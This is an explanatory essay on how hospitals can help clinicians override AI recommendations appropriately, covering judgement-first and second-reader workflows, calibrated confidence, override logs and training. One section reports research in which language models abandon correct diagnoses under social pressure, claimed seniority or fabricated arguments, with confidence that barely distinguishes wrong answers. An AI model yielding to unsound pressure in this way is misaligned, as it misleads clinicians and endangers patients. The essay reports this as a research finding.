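In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 cardiologists and 20 patients in the Netherlands about an algorithm meant to identify people who do not need a heart scan. Five cardiologists and nine patients said a professional should always check the result and be able to overrule it. Two cardiologists and three patients thought a doctor's intuition was a sufficient reason to overrule it. The interviews took place in 2020 and 2021 and concerned a tool the participants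 expected to use, not past decisions to override it.

Drogt and colleagues caution against dismissing AI too quickly. Some cardiologists said they would rely on the algorithm when it confirmed their intuition, which would remove most of its value as a check. Intuition can also reflect bias. Several female patients described heart symptoms that doctors had failed to recognise, and an algorithm designed to account for sex differences might catch such cases. In this setting, overriding the AI could also mean ordering an unnecessary scan. Seven cardiologists and ten patients expected that people with symptoms might still want a scan for reassurance.

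Patients value accuracy as well as a human presence. The University of Michigan's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that US adults were more likely to trust and choose medical AI when it performed better and had regulatory approval. *Patient trust in medical AI* describes research in which people were 18.4 percent more likely to choose a visit that included a clinician, but most often cited the AI's performance as the reason for their choice. Patients may therefore want a clinician present without wanting the clinician's judgement to prevail in every disagreement.

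Ten of the 11 Dutch cardiologists said the healthcare professional should remain fully responsible for decisions made with the algorithm. One of them doubted that the cardiologist would still be responsible if strict directives required one action for a score above six and another for a score below it, because they would leave the cardiologist no choice.

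## Which workflow changes make appropriate override easier?

A hospital can make appropriate override easier by changing when clinicians see the AI's output, what it contains, how much work it takes to accept or override it, and who helps when they disagree. Most of the evidence comes from image reading, where the clinician usually has time to think and the question has one right answer.

### Recording one's own judgement first

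In a judgement-first workflow, the clinician examines the case and records a diagnosis before the software displays its own, then keeps or changes her answer. This mainly protects against persuasion, because a clinician who has not seen the AI's answer cannot shape her examination around it. She can also cite her recorded opinion if she later has to explain an override. The workflow would have helped Melissa Beebe less, because by her account the protocol required the blood draw whatever she thought.

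*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues) compared this workflow with the usual one, in which the AI's answer appears alongside the case. Fourteen radiologists read 240 knee MRI scans with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. They were right on 77 percent of scans when they had to answer first and on 84 percent when they saw the AI's answer at once. Their unaided accuracy was 76 percent, so the AI's answer added only one percentage point once they had committed to a diagnosis.

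The gap was wider in a study of electrocardiograms (ECGs), with 44 medical professionals and a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer were right in 66 percent of cases, compared with 82 percent for those who saw it at once. However, these were separate groups, and the people who answered first were right 54 percent of the time unaided. If the other group had been no better unaided, and its errors had been independent of the AI's, it would have reached only 86 percent even by resolving every disagreement correctly. Its actual result was close to that maximum, which suggests that it may have been more skilled.

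In both studies the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, so relying on it more was likely to help. Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's recommendation may work better when the AI is weaker, or when clinicians often have evidence that it lacks. It also requires two judgements per case instead of one. A radiologist may accept that, but a nurse with a deteriorating patient could answer only a question or two.

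### Settling disagreements without a confrontation

Kempt and Nagel's rule sends a disagreement with the AI to a second doctor. The displacement protocol does the same without showing the AI's answer to either doctor:

1. One clinician records a diagnosis.
2. The software compares it with the AI's. If they match, the diagnosis is final.
3. If they differ, another clinician reads the case without knowing either answer, and that clinician's diagnosis becomes final.

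Nobody has to reject the AI's advice openly, so self-doubt, rank and the work of justifying an override are unlikely to affect the decision. The AI's advice cannot persuade anyone either. Cabitza and colleagues estimated the protocol's accuracy in four tasks, including spinal X-rays and endoscopy videos.

| Accuracy | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
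| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI's answer shown at once | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Judgement first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement had the highest accuracy in three of the four tasks, although its lead over judgement-first on X-rays was not statistically significant. For ECGs, showing the AI's answer immediately worked much better, and displacement did worse than the AI alone.

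The reason becomes clear from the formula for the protocol's expected accuracy. If *H* is the clinicians' average accuracy, *A* is the AI's, and all three make independent errors, the published formula simplifies to

accuracy = *H*² + 2*H*(1 − *H*)*A*.

The first term covers cases that both clinicians would get right, and the second covers cases that only one would, where the AI's answer decides the majority. For the MRI scans, the formula gives 0.76² + 2 × 0.76 × 0.24 × 0.80, or 87 percent, which is what the study found. For the ECGs, it gives 64 percent. The AI was right in about two-thirds of disagreements over ECGs, but the second reader was right only 54 percent of the time, so asking a second reader made the outcome worse.

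The formula also implies that a fairly weak AI can help strong clinicians. If clinicians are 85 percent accurate, an AI that is only 70 percent accurate would raise the protocol's accuracy to about 90 percent. But this depends on the clinicians and the AI making errors independently. For endoscopy, the formula predicted 89 percent and the study found 85 percent, perhaps because the clinicians and the AI tended to misjudge the same videos.

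The displacement protocol was only simulated, using participants' recorded answers. A computer picked one participant's answer, compared it with the AI's, and picked another participant's answer if they differed. The simulation therefore leaves out delays, and real second readers might behave differently once they realised that they received only disputed cases. The protocol would need 126 to 139 judgements per 100 cases in these four tasks, fewer than judgement-first, but some must come from another qualified person.

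Displacement suits a scan that two people can read separately. It would have worked badly for Adam Hart's patient, because a physician working from the electronic record might never have learned about the dialysis catheter, and Hart would have had no chance to explain it before the physician overruled him.

### Withholding the answer or handing over the case

Software can also withhold a recommendation that is unlikely to help, for example when the model's confidence is low or the patient differs greatly from those in its training data. Clinicians then have fewer weak recommendations to override and may pay more attention to the recommendations they still see.

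Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system in which a language model reads reports of spinal scans and handles the clear ones itself. It estimates the probability *p* that a disorder is present and calculates its certainty as 2 × |*p* − 0.5|, so a probability of 0.95 gives a certainty of 0.9 and a probability of 0.6 gives 0.2. Reports with a certainty below a chosen threshold go to a person, along with the model's main reason for and main reason against the disorder being present.

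When a system gives reasons on both sides, a clinician has something to check instead of just accepting or rejecting a bare number. Strong and colleagues tested their system with 20 researchers who had biomedical backgrounds but did not specialise in spinal disorders. Each read the 30 reports on which the model was least certain, and saw its guidance only after giving an answer that differed from the model's. Strong and colleagues present this pilot as evidence that the system works, but it used written reports and involved no treatment decisions.

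Withholding estimates when the software is uncertain has two dangers. Staff may take a missing estimate as reassurance, so the screen should distinguish "no estimate" from "low risk". The software may also have high confidence only because it lacks a crucial fact, such as the patient's dialysis catheter, and would then not hand the case over to the clinician.

A milder option is to give clinicians the relevant information without a recommendation. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) compared six kinds of decision support in simulated consultations between clinicians from Britain's National Health Service and actors playing patients. Some only highlighted relevant information, while others recommended whether to start insulin or advise a caesarean section. Clinicians and actors worried about what would happen if the clinician and the AI disagreed, and expected the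 clinician to be liable. A tool that displays a patient's falling blood pressure without recommending a treatment creates no such disagreement. But clinicians then lose the benefit of correct recommendations, which can be large when the AI is more accurate than they are.

### Showing calibrated confidence

An AI's displayed confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its recommendations are right. For example, about 80 percent of the recommendations it labels 80 percent certain should be right. Calibrated confidence lets a clinician who doubts her own judgement see when the software has little basis for its answer, and it helps a colleague who hears both opinions weigh them.

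The usual measure of calibration can hide errors where they matter most. It groups patients by predicted risk, finds the gap between predicted and actual risk in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a sepsis tool correctly gives 990 patients a risk of about 2 percent, but gives ten others a risk of 90 percent when only five of them have sepsis. The gap for those ten is 40 points, yet the overall error is only 0.4 points. Strong and colleagues propose giving small groups more weight, which would raise the overall error in this example to about 1.5 points. With either weighting, a hospital should check calibration separately for patients who set off alerts, ward by ward, because those are the patients staff have to make decisions about.

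Even a well-calibrated confidence display can have side effects. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) cites a breast cancer study in which high confidence scores led to over-reliance and less accurate diagnoses, while low scores slowed decisions.

Their own study reports that confidence scores and clearer explanations helped reduce the override rate from 87.64 to 33.29 percent. But no clinician in it accepted or overrode anything. A language model produced diagnoses for 6,689 past cardiovascular cases from a Boston hospital, then rated its own confidence and the clarity of its explanations. A formula scored each diagnosis, and the study counted scores below a threshold as overrides. For the clearest explanations, the threshold was 0.55 and the formula was

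score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length.

"Similarity" compares the AI's diagnosis with the one in the hospital's records, and "length" favours diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters. A diagnosis of that length with a confidence of 0.9 would score at least 0.68 and pass, even with the lowest similarity the formula allows.

The override rate fell as the researchers adjusted these settings and refined the model. Diagnoses with high confidence passed more often largely because the formula counts confidence in their favor. Doctors also could not use the method at the bedside, because it needs the recorded diagnosis, which they would still be trying to reach. Yu and colleagues plan to compare its results with physicians' real overrides.

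Even if real clinicians had produced the same fall, it would not show that their overrides had improved. Suppose an AI gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and every override of wrong advice leads to the right treatment.

| | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Override rate | Patients treated wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15 of 20 | 15 of 80 | 30% | 20 |
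| Clinicians stop overriding right advice | 15 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 15% | 5 |
| Clinicians stop overriding wrong advice | 0 of 20 | 15 of 80 | 15% | 35 |

The override rate halves in both of the lower rows, but patients do much better in one and much worse in the other. A hospital that tracks only the override rate cannot tell whether patients are doing better or worse.

### Equal effort for accepting and rejecting

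Equal effort means that accepting and rejecting a recommendation take the same number of steps, neither option is selected in advance, and clinicians give a short reason for both or for neither. This addresses the documentation burden that nurses describe, but not a lack of authority.

In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) report that adding friction through a confirmation step raised acceptance of an AI's mental health assessments by 23 percent. The "psychologists" were computer programs that followed coded rules in 480,000 simulations. One rule changed an override to an acceptance whenever the program's tendency to override fell below a set level of friction. This rule can only raise acceptance, whether or not the AI is right.

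Making overrides harder is sometimes useful. Cenacchi and colleagues also cite real prescribing systems in which asking clinicians to justify an exception reduced inappropriate prescriptions. Extra steps make sense for high-priority drug interaction alerts if local reviews show that most overrides are unjustified. They make less sense when following the recommendation can cause serious harm, such as when it calls for a large volume of fluid. To limit paperwork, a hospital might ask for a reason only for these higher-risk recommendations, whether the clinician follows or overrides them.

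### The override rules at a Shenzhen hospital

*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in Shenzhen, China, that has written down who may override which AI recommendations. Its 26-bed pilot ward for soft tissue injuries began using the full system in April 2025. The AI suggests nursing tasks, herbal formulas and acupuncture points, and classifies patients' conditions according to traditional Chinese medicine.

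Licensed physicians may override any recommendation. Nurses may reject suggested tasks, such as measuring vital signs or repositioning a patient, but must consult a physician before overriding a recommendation about diagnosis or treatment. The system logs every override for audit.

Before the AI's classification enters a patient's record, the software checks it against symptoms and test results, and then a physician with at least three years' experience in the specialty reviews it alongside the original data. The physician can accept it as it is, but must record a reason to modify it or write a new classification to reject it. This extra work favours acceptance. The liability rules do too, because they specifically make a clinician liable for harm that results from overriding a correct recommendation, but have no equivalent provision for accepting a wrong one, beyond clinicians' general responsibility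 for final decisions.

The Shenzhen rules are still clearer than the ones Beebe and UC Davis described so differently, because a nurse can tell which recommendations she may reject alone. But the published rules set no time limit for a physician to respond, and they don't cover what the nurse should do in the meantime. The ward promises to respond within ten seconds when patients call for help, and nurses who dispute a treatment need a comparable promise.

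Peng and colleagues report that the median response time to alerts fell from 8.4 to 2.1 minutes after the system was introduced. Faster responses may help patients, but the study's stated outcomes do not include how often staff overrode the AI or whether they were right to. The rules are an example of how to assign decision rights, but their effect on clinicians' decisions is unknown.

### A colleague who can settle the disagreement

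For urgent alerts, a hospital could name a physician on each shift to take calls, set a response time of a few minutes, and automatically route unanswered calls to a deputy. This addresses the problem of rank, because a nurse who disagrees with a supervisor can make a call that the rules expect of her instead of having to persuade the supervisor.

The evidence that consulting a second person makes override easier is mostly indirect. When Rank and Jacobson repeated Hofling's experiment, nurses who knew the drug and could talk to peers rarely obeyed the dangerous order. The ECG results suggest that the second person must also be good at the task. A physician who knows little about dialysis, for example, may just repeat the protocol.

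The order of the conversation may matter too. If the nurse begins with "the sepsis alert says fluids, but I disagree", the physician hears the AI's answer before the facts. The nurse could instead describe the blood pressure, the catheter and the signs of infection, ask what the physician would do, and only then mention the recommendation. As in the judgement-first workflow, the physician would reach a view before hearing the AI's, but without another form to fill in.

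The drawback is that each disputed alert interrupts the named physician. If a hospital has 40 sepsis alerts a day and nurses dispute one in ten, the physician receives four extra calls. If they dispute half, the physician receives 20, and the hospital probably needs to fix the alert or the protocol instead of adding staff to take the calls.

### Arguing with a language model

A clinician who disagrees with a language model may be tempted to explain her objection to the model and see whether it changes its answer, instead of calling a colleague. Language models do respond to a doctor's reasons, contrary to what Kempt and Nagel wrote about software in 2021, but they often respond to bad reasons as well as good ones.

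*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 308 exam-style cases, each with five possible answers. All three switched to a clinician's answer more often when the prompt attributed it to a domain specialist than to a medical student. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 3.5 to 14.4 percent.

Arguments had a much larger effect than seniority. In one experiment, GPT-4o, an older model, answered a question and then received a message saying its answer was wrong. Some messages included an argument for the clinician's answer. The researchers took this argument from the question's published explanation if the clinician was right, and used a plausible one written by GPT-4o if the clinician was wrong.

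The last column below applies these results to the invented clinician who is right in 31 percent of disagreements with an AI. It gives the chance that she is right after the model switches to her answer.

| What the clinician provided | Model switched when the clinician was right | Model switched when the clinician was wrong | Chance that the clinician is right after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 19.6% | 1.2% | 88% |
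| Answer and seniority | 28.3% | 3.8% | 77% |
| Answer and argument | 93.5% | 31.2% | 57% |
| Answer, argument and seniority | 97.8% | 38.7% | 53% |

The more a clinician does to persuade the model, the weaker its agreement is as evidence that she is right. If the model switches to her answer after a full argument from a senior doctor, she is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A refusal to switch would be more informative, because the model rarely kept its answer when given a valid argument. These estimates are rough because they combine exam questions with an invented clinician, and real mistaken arguments may be less polished than the fabricated ones.

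Other forms of pressure also changed GPT-4o's answers without adding any medical evidence. Telling it that one physician preferred a particular wrong answer changed 1.4 percent of its correct answers, while telling it that three physicians did changed 22 percent. Adding that a clinical guideline supported the model's original answer cut these rates to almost zero, although the model never checked the guideline. In one set of high-risk cases, the model's stated confidence was little help in spotting wrong answers, averaging 91.5 out of 100 for those and 92.0 for correct ones.

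Zhu and colleagues note that making models harder to persuade would not solve the problem, because valid arguments corrected nearly all of GPT-4o's initial errors. A clinician can probably learn more by giving the model facts it lacks, such as the catheter, and asking for arguments for and against treatment without revealing her own opinion or rank. If she has already argued her side, she should not count the model's agreement as an independent second opinion. None of this applies to an ordinary sepsis score, which does not respond to arguments.

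### Reviewing override logs for learning

A hospital can use an override log to find where its software fails, if staff write honest reasons in it. They are unlikely to if managers also use the log to rank them. Hospitals could therefore have a separate group review the log and remove names before wider discussion, while handling suspected misconduct through the normal process. A clinician who repeatedly dismisses sound warnings still needs feedback, but a clinical colleague can give it privately.

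Yu and colleagues recommend recording the model's confidence, its explanation, the threshold that applied and the final decision. The log should also include the clinician's reason and any facts missing from the software's data, so that reviewers can judge the decision on what the clinician knew. Reviewers should make that judgment before learning the patient's outcome.

The review should also include a random sample of accepted recommendations. Suppose nurses accept 900 of 1,000 alerts and override 100. If reviewers read only the overrides, they may find 20 mistakes and urge more compliance, while missing 60 cases in which nurses followed wrong advice. A random sample of 90 accepted alerts would contain about six of these cases on average. Reviewers could then ask the nurses what they believed at the time, to learn who missed the error and who followed the advice without agreeing with it.

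Such reviews take clinicians' time, and small hospitals may need months to collect enough cases. They also help future patients more than they help the nurse's current patient.

### The dialysis patient in a redesigned pathway

The following pathway is hypothetical, and no hospital has tested it as a whole. The sepsis alert appears while Hart is listening to the ambulance report. It immediately prompts staff to take the low-risk steps of measuring vital signs, drawing blood and calling for a medical assessment. It does not yet recommend fluids.

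At the bedside, the screen prompts Hart to record whether he suspects an infection and whether anything could make a large volume of fluid dangerous, with kidney failure, dialysis and heart failure listed as options. He finds the patient's catheter and selects dialysis. The software then withholds its standard fluid recommendation and displays a notice that it has no estimate of whether fluids are safe for her. It still shows her risk of sepsis and how often alerts at that level have been right in this emergency department.

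Hart can choose "give fluids" or "hold fluids", each with one tap and a short reason. If he holds, the system calls the named emergency physician, who has two minutes to respond before the call goes to a deputy. The charge nurse can add her view but cannot cancel the hold. Hart describes the low blood pressure and the catheter before mentioning the protocol. The physician can then order a drug to raise the blood pressure, a slow infusion or both, and can start antibiotics if infection seems likely.

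Reviewers later read the case with names removed. If the hospital's records listed the patient's dialysis but the alert did not use that information, the reviewers can ask the developer to include it. If the records did not list the dialysis, the bedside question is still needed.

The pathway will sometimes delay fluids for patients who need them. Suppose nurses hold fluids after 50 of 1,000 alerts and are right in 30 of those cases. The other 20 patients wait a few minutes longer for treatment, which may be acceptable if the physician answers promptly but not if nobody does. The hospital has to decide in advance what happens when both calls go unanswered. If the patient has a listed danger such as dialysis, the nurse could continue to hold fluids, stay at the bedside and call the emergency team. Otherwise, the nurse could start the standard fluids.

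## Can training teach clinicians when to override?

Even in a well-designed workflow, a clinician has to notice that a recommendation is wrong, decide how far to trust her own judgement, and tell someone who can change the plan. She may be good at one of these and poor at another, so training in one may not improve the others.

### Detecting a wrong recommendation

General courses in AI literacy explain what the software can do and how it fails. The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had each completed 20 hours of such training, yet flawed advice still lowered their scores. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

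Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they apparently noticed that it had changed their minds but couldn't tell whether it had helped.

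Practice with software that fails seems to work better than a warning. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. Software sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. They warned all the students that the software could fail and told them to check it. During training, it gave no alarm for two of ten faults for half the students, and handled all ten correctly for the other half.

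In the test that followed, the software handled its first nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had practised with missed faults, 18 percent overlooked it, compared with 80 percent of those who had only received the warning. When the software missed another fault later, 18 percent of the first group and 22 percent of the second overlooked it. The second group had apparently learned more from the first missed fault than from the warning.

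The practice did not carry over to a different kind of failure. When the software gave a false diagnosis at the end of the test, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most of them had skipped at least some of the readings that would have exposed the error, but about a fifth had looked at every relevant reading and followed the diagnosis anyway. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that found the reverse. False diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but not watch more closely for missed faults.

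If clinicians learn in the same way, training nurses on patients whose sepsis the software missed would not teach them to question an order for fluids. They would need to practise with missed cases, false alerts, and correct alerts that recommend the wrong treatment. But the experiment was small and its participants were not clinicians. They were also tested soon after the training, so the experiment does not show how long the extra vigilance lasts. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The spacecraft results are compatible with that, because practice reduced one kind of error without eliminating it.

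Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce physicians' automation bias by changing the display. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports their randomised trial, in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

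The traffic light flagged doubtful advice for physicians, so the trial does not show that they became better at finding errors without it. If all the models made the same error, the light would show green beside a wrong answer, which could make the error harder to catch.

### Why experience alone may not teach detection

The engineering students learned quickly from the first missed fault, presumably because the system's readings soon showed that something had gone wrong. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and they too found that failures strongly affected what people did next.

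On a ward, failures are harder to see. A patient who receives antibiotics after a false sepsis alert will often recover, and staff may credit the treatment. If the patient gets worse, it may happen days later on another ward. Suppose a nurse receives 200 alerts a year, ten of which recommend the wrong treatment. If she follows five of those ten and later hears that one was wrong, she has only one mistake to learn from that year.

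Fast feedback may not be enough either. Physicians in experiments by Vinas and colleagues learned each patient's outcome immediately but still came to believe in a meaningless AI classification. Clinicians can also draw the wrong lesson from outcomes, because a patient may die after a justified override and recover after a careless one. They therefore need someone to review their decisions against what they could have known at the time.

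### Knowing how far to trust oneself

A person's confidence, like an AI's displayed confidence, is calibrated if it matches how often they are right. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of ten answers and gets seven right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, ran three experiments on whether people use AI advice better when their confidence is better calibrated. The participants were online workers, not clinicians, and they guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first experiment, which had 94 participants, those with poorly calibrated confidence tended to make more mistakes both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

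The second experiment, with 241 participants and no AI, compared three exercises:

- **Thinking the opposite.** Participants gave reasons why their answer might be wrong before they rated their confidence.
- **Betting.** They staked up to ten coins on each answer, which they could later exchange for money.
- **Feedback.** They completed 20 practice cases and learned after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low.

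Thinking the opposite and feedback both improved calibration, while betting made no significant difference. Participants found thinking the opposite more mentally demanding, which would be a drawback on a busy shift. People who did none of the exercises had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups rated theirs.

In the third experiment, 117 participants received advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. The 57 who had first completed the feedback exercise made fewer mistakes when the AI was right, and their final decisions were more accurate overall. They did not make significantly fewer mistakes when the AI was wrong. When they and the AI disagreed, they more often chose the answer given with more confidence, so they made more errors when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.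 They had also seen 20 extra cases with answers, so part of their improvement may have come from knowing the task better.

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint from November 2026, tested whether people can learn calibration by watching an AI. The 300 participants, again online novices, estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. They judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each, then 100 more with the AI's answer after each, and finally 180 without help.

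The AI was right about 94 percent of the time in every group, but the display varied. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast". Calibration improved only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, where calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041 (0 is perfect). All three groups became slightly better at classifying cells, with no clear difference between them.

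The novices started out far too certain, and the cautious AI made them less certain in general without teaching them which cells they were likely to get wrong. The same display might harm a nurse who already underrates her own judgement by lowering her confidence further. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* warns that its result does not justify secretly misreporting a model's certainty. The study tested participants only within the same session.

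To decide when to override, a clinician needs to know which cases she is more likely than the AI to get right, and becoming less certain in general does not teach her that. Suppose she is right in 70 percent of cases and the AI in 80 percent. If she learns to be 70 percent sure of every answer, she is perfectly calibrated but has no reason to prefer her own judgement in any particular case. Suppose instead she learns that she is right 90 percent of the time on one half of the cases and 50 percent on the other, while the AI is right 80 percent of the time on both. If she keeps her own answers on the first half and takes the AI's on the second, she will be right 85 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the AI alone.

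There is less evidence from clinicians. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* describes a tool that helps clinicians diagnose autism in children. Clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the tool's suggestion was correct and 40 percent when it was wrong. They were more confident with the tool, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy. The study did not try to train their confidence.

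### Speaking up

Airlines began training crews to speak up after accidents in which a junior member noticed a danger but failed to get the captain to act. Graded assertion gives the speaker a series of increasingly firm statements. The series in TeamSTEPPS, a team-training programme from AHRQ, is "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue".

A nurse in Adam Hart's position could first say she is concerned about the fluids because the patient is on dialysis. If the charge nurse tells her to go ahead, she could say she is uncomfortable because the fluid may end up in the patient's lungs. Finally, she would call it a safety issue, say she is holding the fluids, and phone the physician.

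Under the two-challenge rule, a person who gets no adequate response to a concern raises it again and, if that fails too, takes stronger action. In a cockpit this can mean taking the controls, while in a hospital it usually means going to someone more senior. Because the rule makes persistence part of the job, a second challenge may seem less like a personal attack. The rule also gives the colleague being challenged two chances to explain why the objection is mistaken, which can prevent a needless override.

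Knowing the phrases does not guarantee that people will use them. *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule* (Pian-Smith et al., 2009) reported that anaesthesia trainees challenged senior doctors more effectively in a simulated operation after discussing the rule. However, the study had no comparison group, and the trainees had already been through one simulation. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) was a stronger test, which randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took the workshop first did not speak up significantly more. Uncertainty about the problem was one of the obstacles they mentioned most, which suggests that speaking up depends partly on the other two skills.

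Neither study involved AI. An alert cannot respond to a challenge, so the clinician has to challenge whoever is acting on the alert. That person may reply that they did not make the recommendation and that the protocol requires them to follow it. Challenging them twice may then achieve nothing unless the hospital has named someone who can change the plan. A language model does respond to objections, but it may change its recommendation in response to a bad argument.

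Software may make speaking up easier in one respect. A nurse can say that the alert did not account for the patient's dialysis, which lets her supervisor change the plan without admitting a mistake.

### A simulation session with right and wrong advice

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends that clinicians make their own assessment first and pause when the AI's output conflicts with what they find at the bedside. These recommendations don't come from a trial. The following session applies them to emergency nurses, but it is hypothetical and untested.

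Each nurse works through 20 short cases on a copy of the hospital's sepsis software. The software's recommendation is right in 12 cases and wrong in eight. The wrong ones include missed sepsis, false alerts and dangerous treatments, and several of the right ones look odd at first. The trainer explains that errors are more common in the exercise than on the ward, so that nurses don't return to work distrusting a tool that is usually right.

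1. The nurse reads the record, examines an actor or mannequin, and writes down her plan.
2. The software displays its recommendation.
3. She records privately what she now believes is right, and how sure she is.
4. She acts. In half of the cases, an actor playing the charge nurse urges her to follow the software. She can telephone a physician, also played by an actor.

A nurse's score is the average of two percentages: the share of right recommendations she follows and the share of wrong ones she overrides. A nurse who always follows the AI and one who always overrides it would both score 50 percent, so nurses with the same score may need different help.

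| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right recommendations | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Overrode wrong recommendations | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Score | 73% | 73% |
| Privately identified wrong recommendations as wrong | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Nurse A recognised all eight errors but complied without agreeing in three cases, so she needs practice in speaking up, or a better rule. Nurse B missed three of the errors and needs practice in spotting them. Both should also discuss the two sound recommendations they rejected.

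Because the nurse writes down her first plan, the trainer can also calculate her relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance and compare them with published results. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, for example, did about equally well on both.

After each case, the trainer reveals the answer and discusses which facts were available. One case should end badly despite a justified override, and the nurse should still get credit for the override. A single decision about a wrong recommendation changes the score by about six points, so the results are too rough to rank staff. A repeat session with new cases three months later would show whether the skills had lasted.

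### When routine use erodes the skill

A clinician can override an AI competently only if she can still do the task without it. Liu and colleagues call the loss of an established ability "deskilling", and use "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI before they have learned to reason through a case. They argue that using software to retrieve facts can free a clinician's attention for harder thinking, but that letting it reason for her weakens her skills. Their review cites studies in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, though this may be because people with weaker skills use AI more.

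Budzyń and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 percent after it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may account for some of the decline.

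Such a loss makes overrides less likely to be right. The hypothetical clinician who is right in 31 percent of her disagreements with an AI would be right in only 21 percent if her own accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent. She would then have more reason to defer to the AI, and deferring would give her even less practice.

Liu and colleagues recommend a supervision method, DEFT-AI, which applies the judgement-first workflow to trainees. They also suggest giving students AI-generated lists of diagnoses in which some options sound plausible but do not fit the patient's physiology. Experienced clinicians could keep in practice by working without AI on some days, but their patients would then go without a tool that may be more accurate. Practising on past cases avoids that problem but takes time away from patients.

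A hospital may reasonably decide that some skills are no longer worth maintaining. It should then find another way to check the software on tasks that need those skills, instead of relying on clinicians' right to override it.

### Whether training shifts the problem onto staff

Training may let a hospital treat a faulty tool or rule as a weakness in its staff. A half-day course is cheaper than replacing a sepsis model, rewriting a protocol or paying for another physician at night. After an injury, the hospital could also cite the course as evidence that the nurse should have known better. If Beebe described her hospital's rules accurately, she would have needed a physician's approval to override on the ward even with a perfect score in the simulation.

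The objection is strongest against training clinicians to speak up, because speaking up achieves little unless someone has the authority to respond. It is weaker against training them to detect errors, because a hospital can correct the errors it knows about but still needs clinicians to notice the ones it has not anticipated, such as a recommendation that ignores a dialysis catheter.

The private record in the simulation can help separate the two problems. If three of 40 nurses follow a recommendation they have just described as wrong, those three may benefit from coaching. If 30 of the 40 do, the hospital should change the rule or the way it enforces it.
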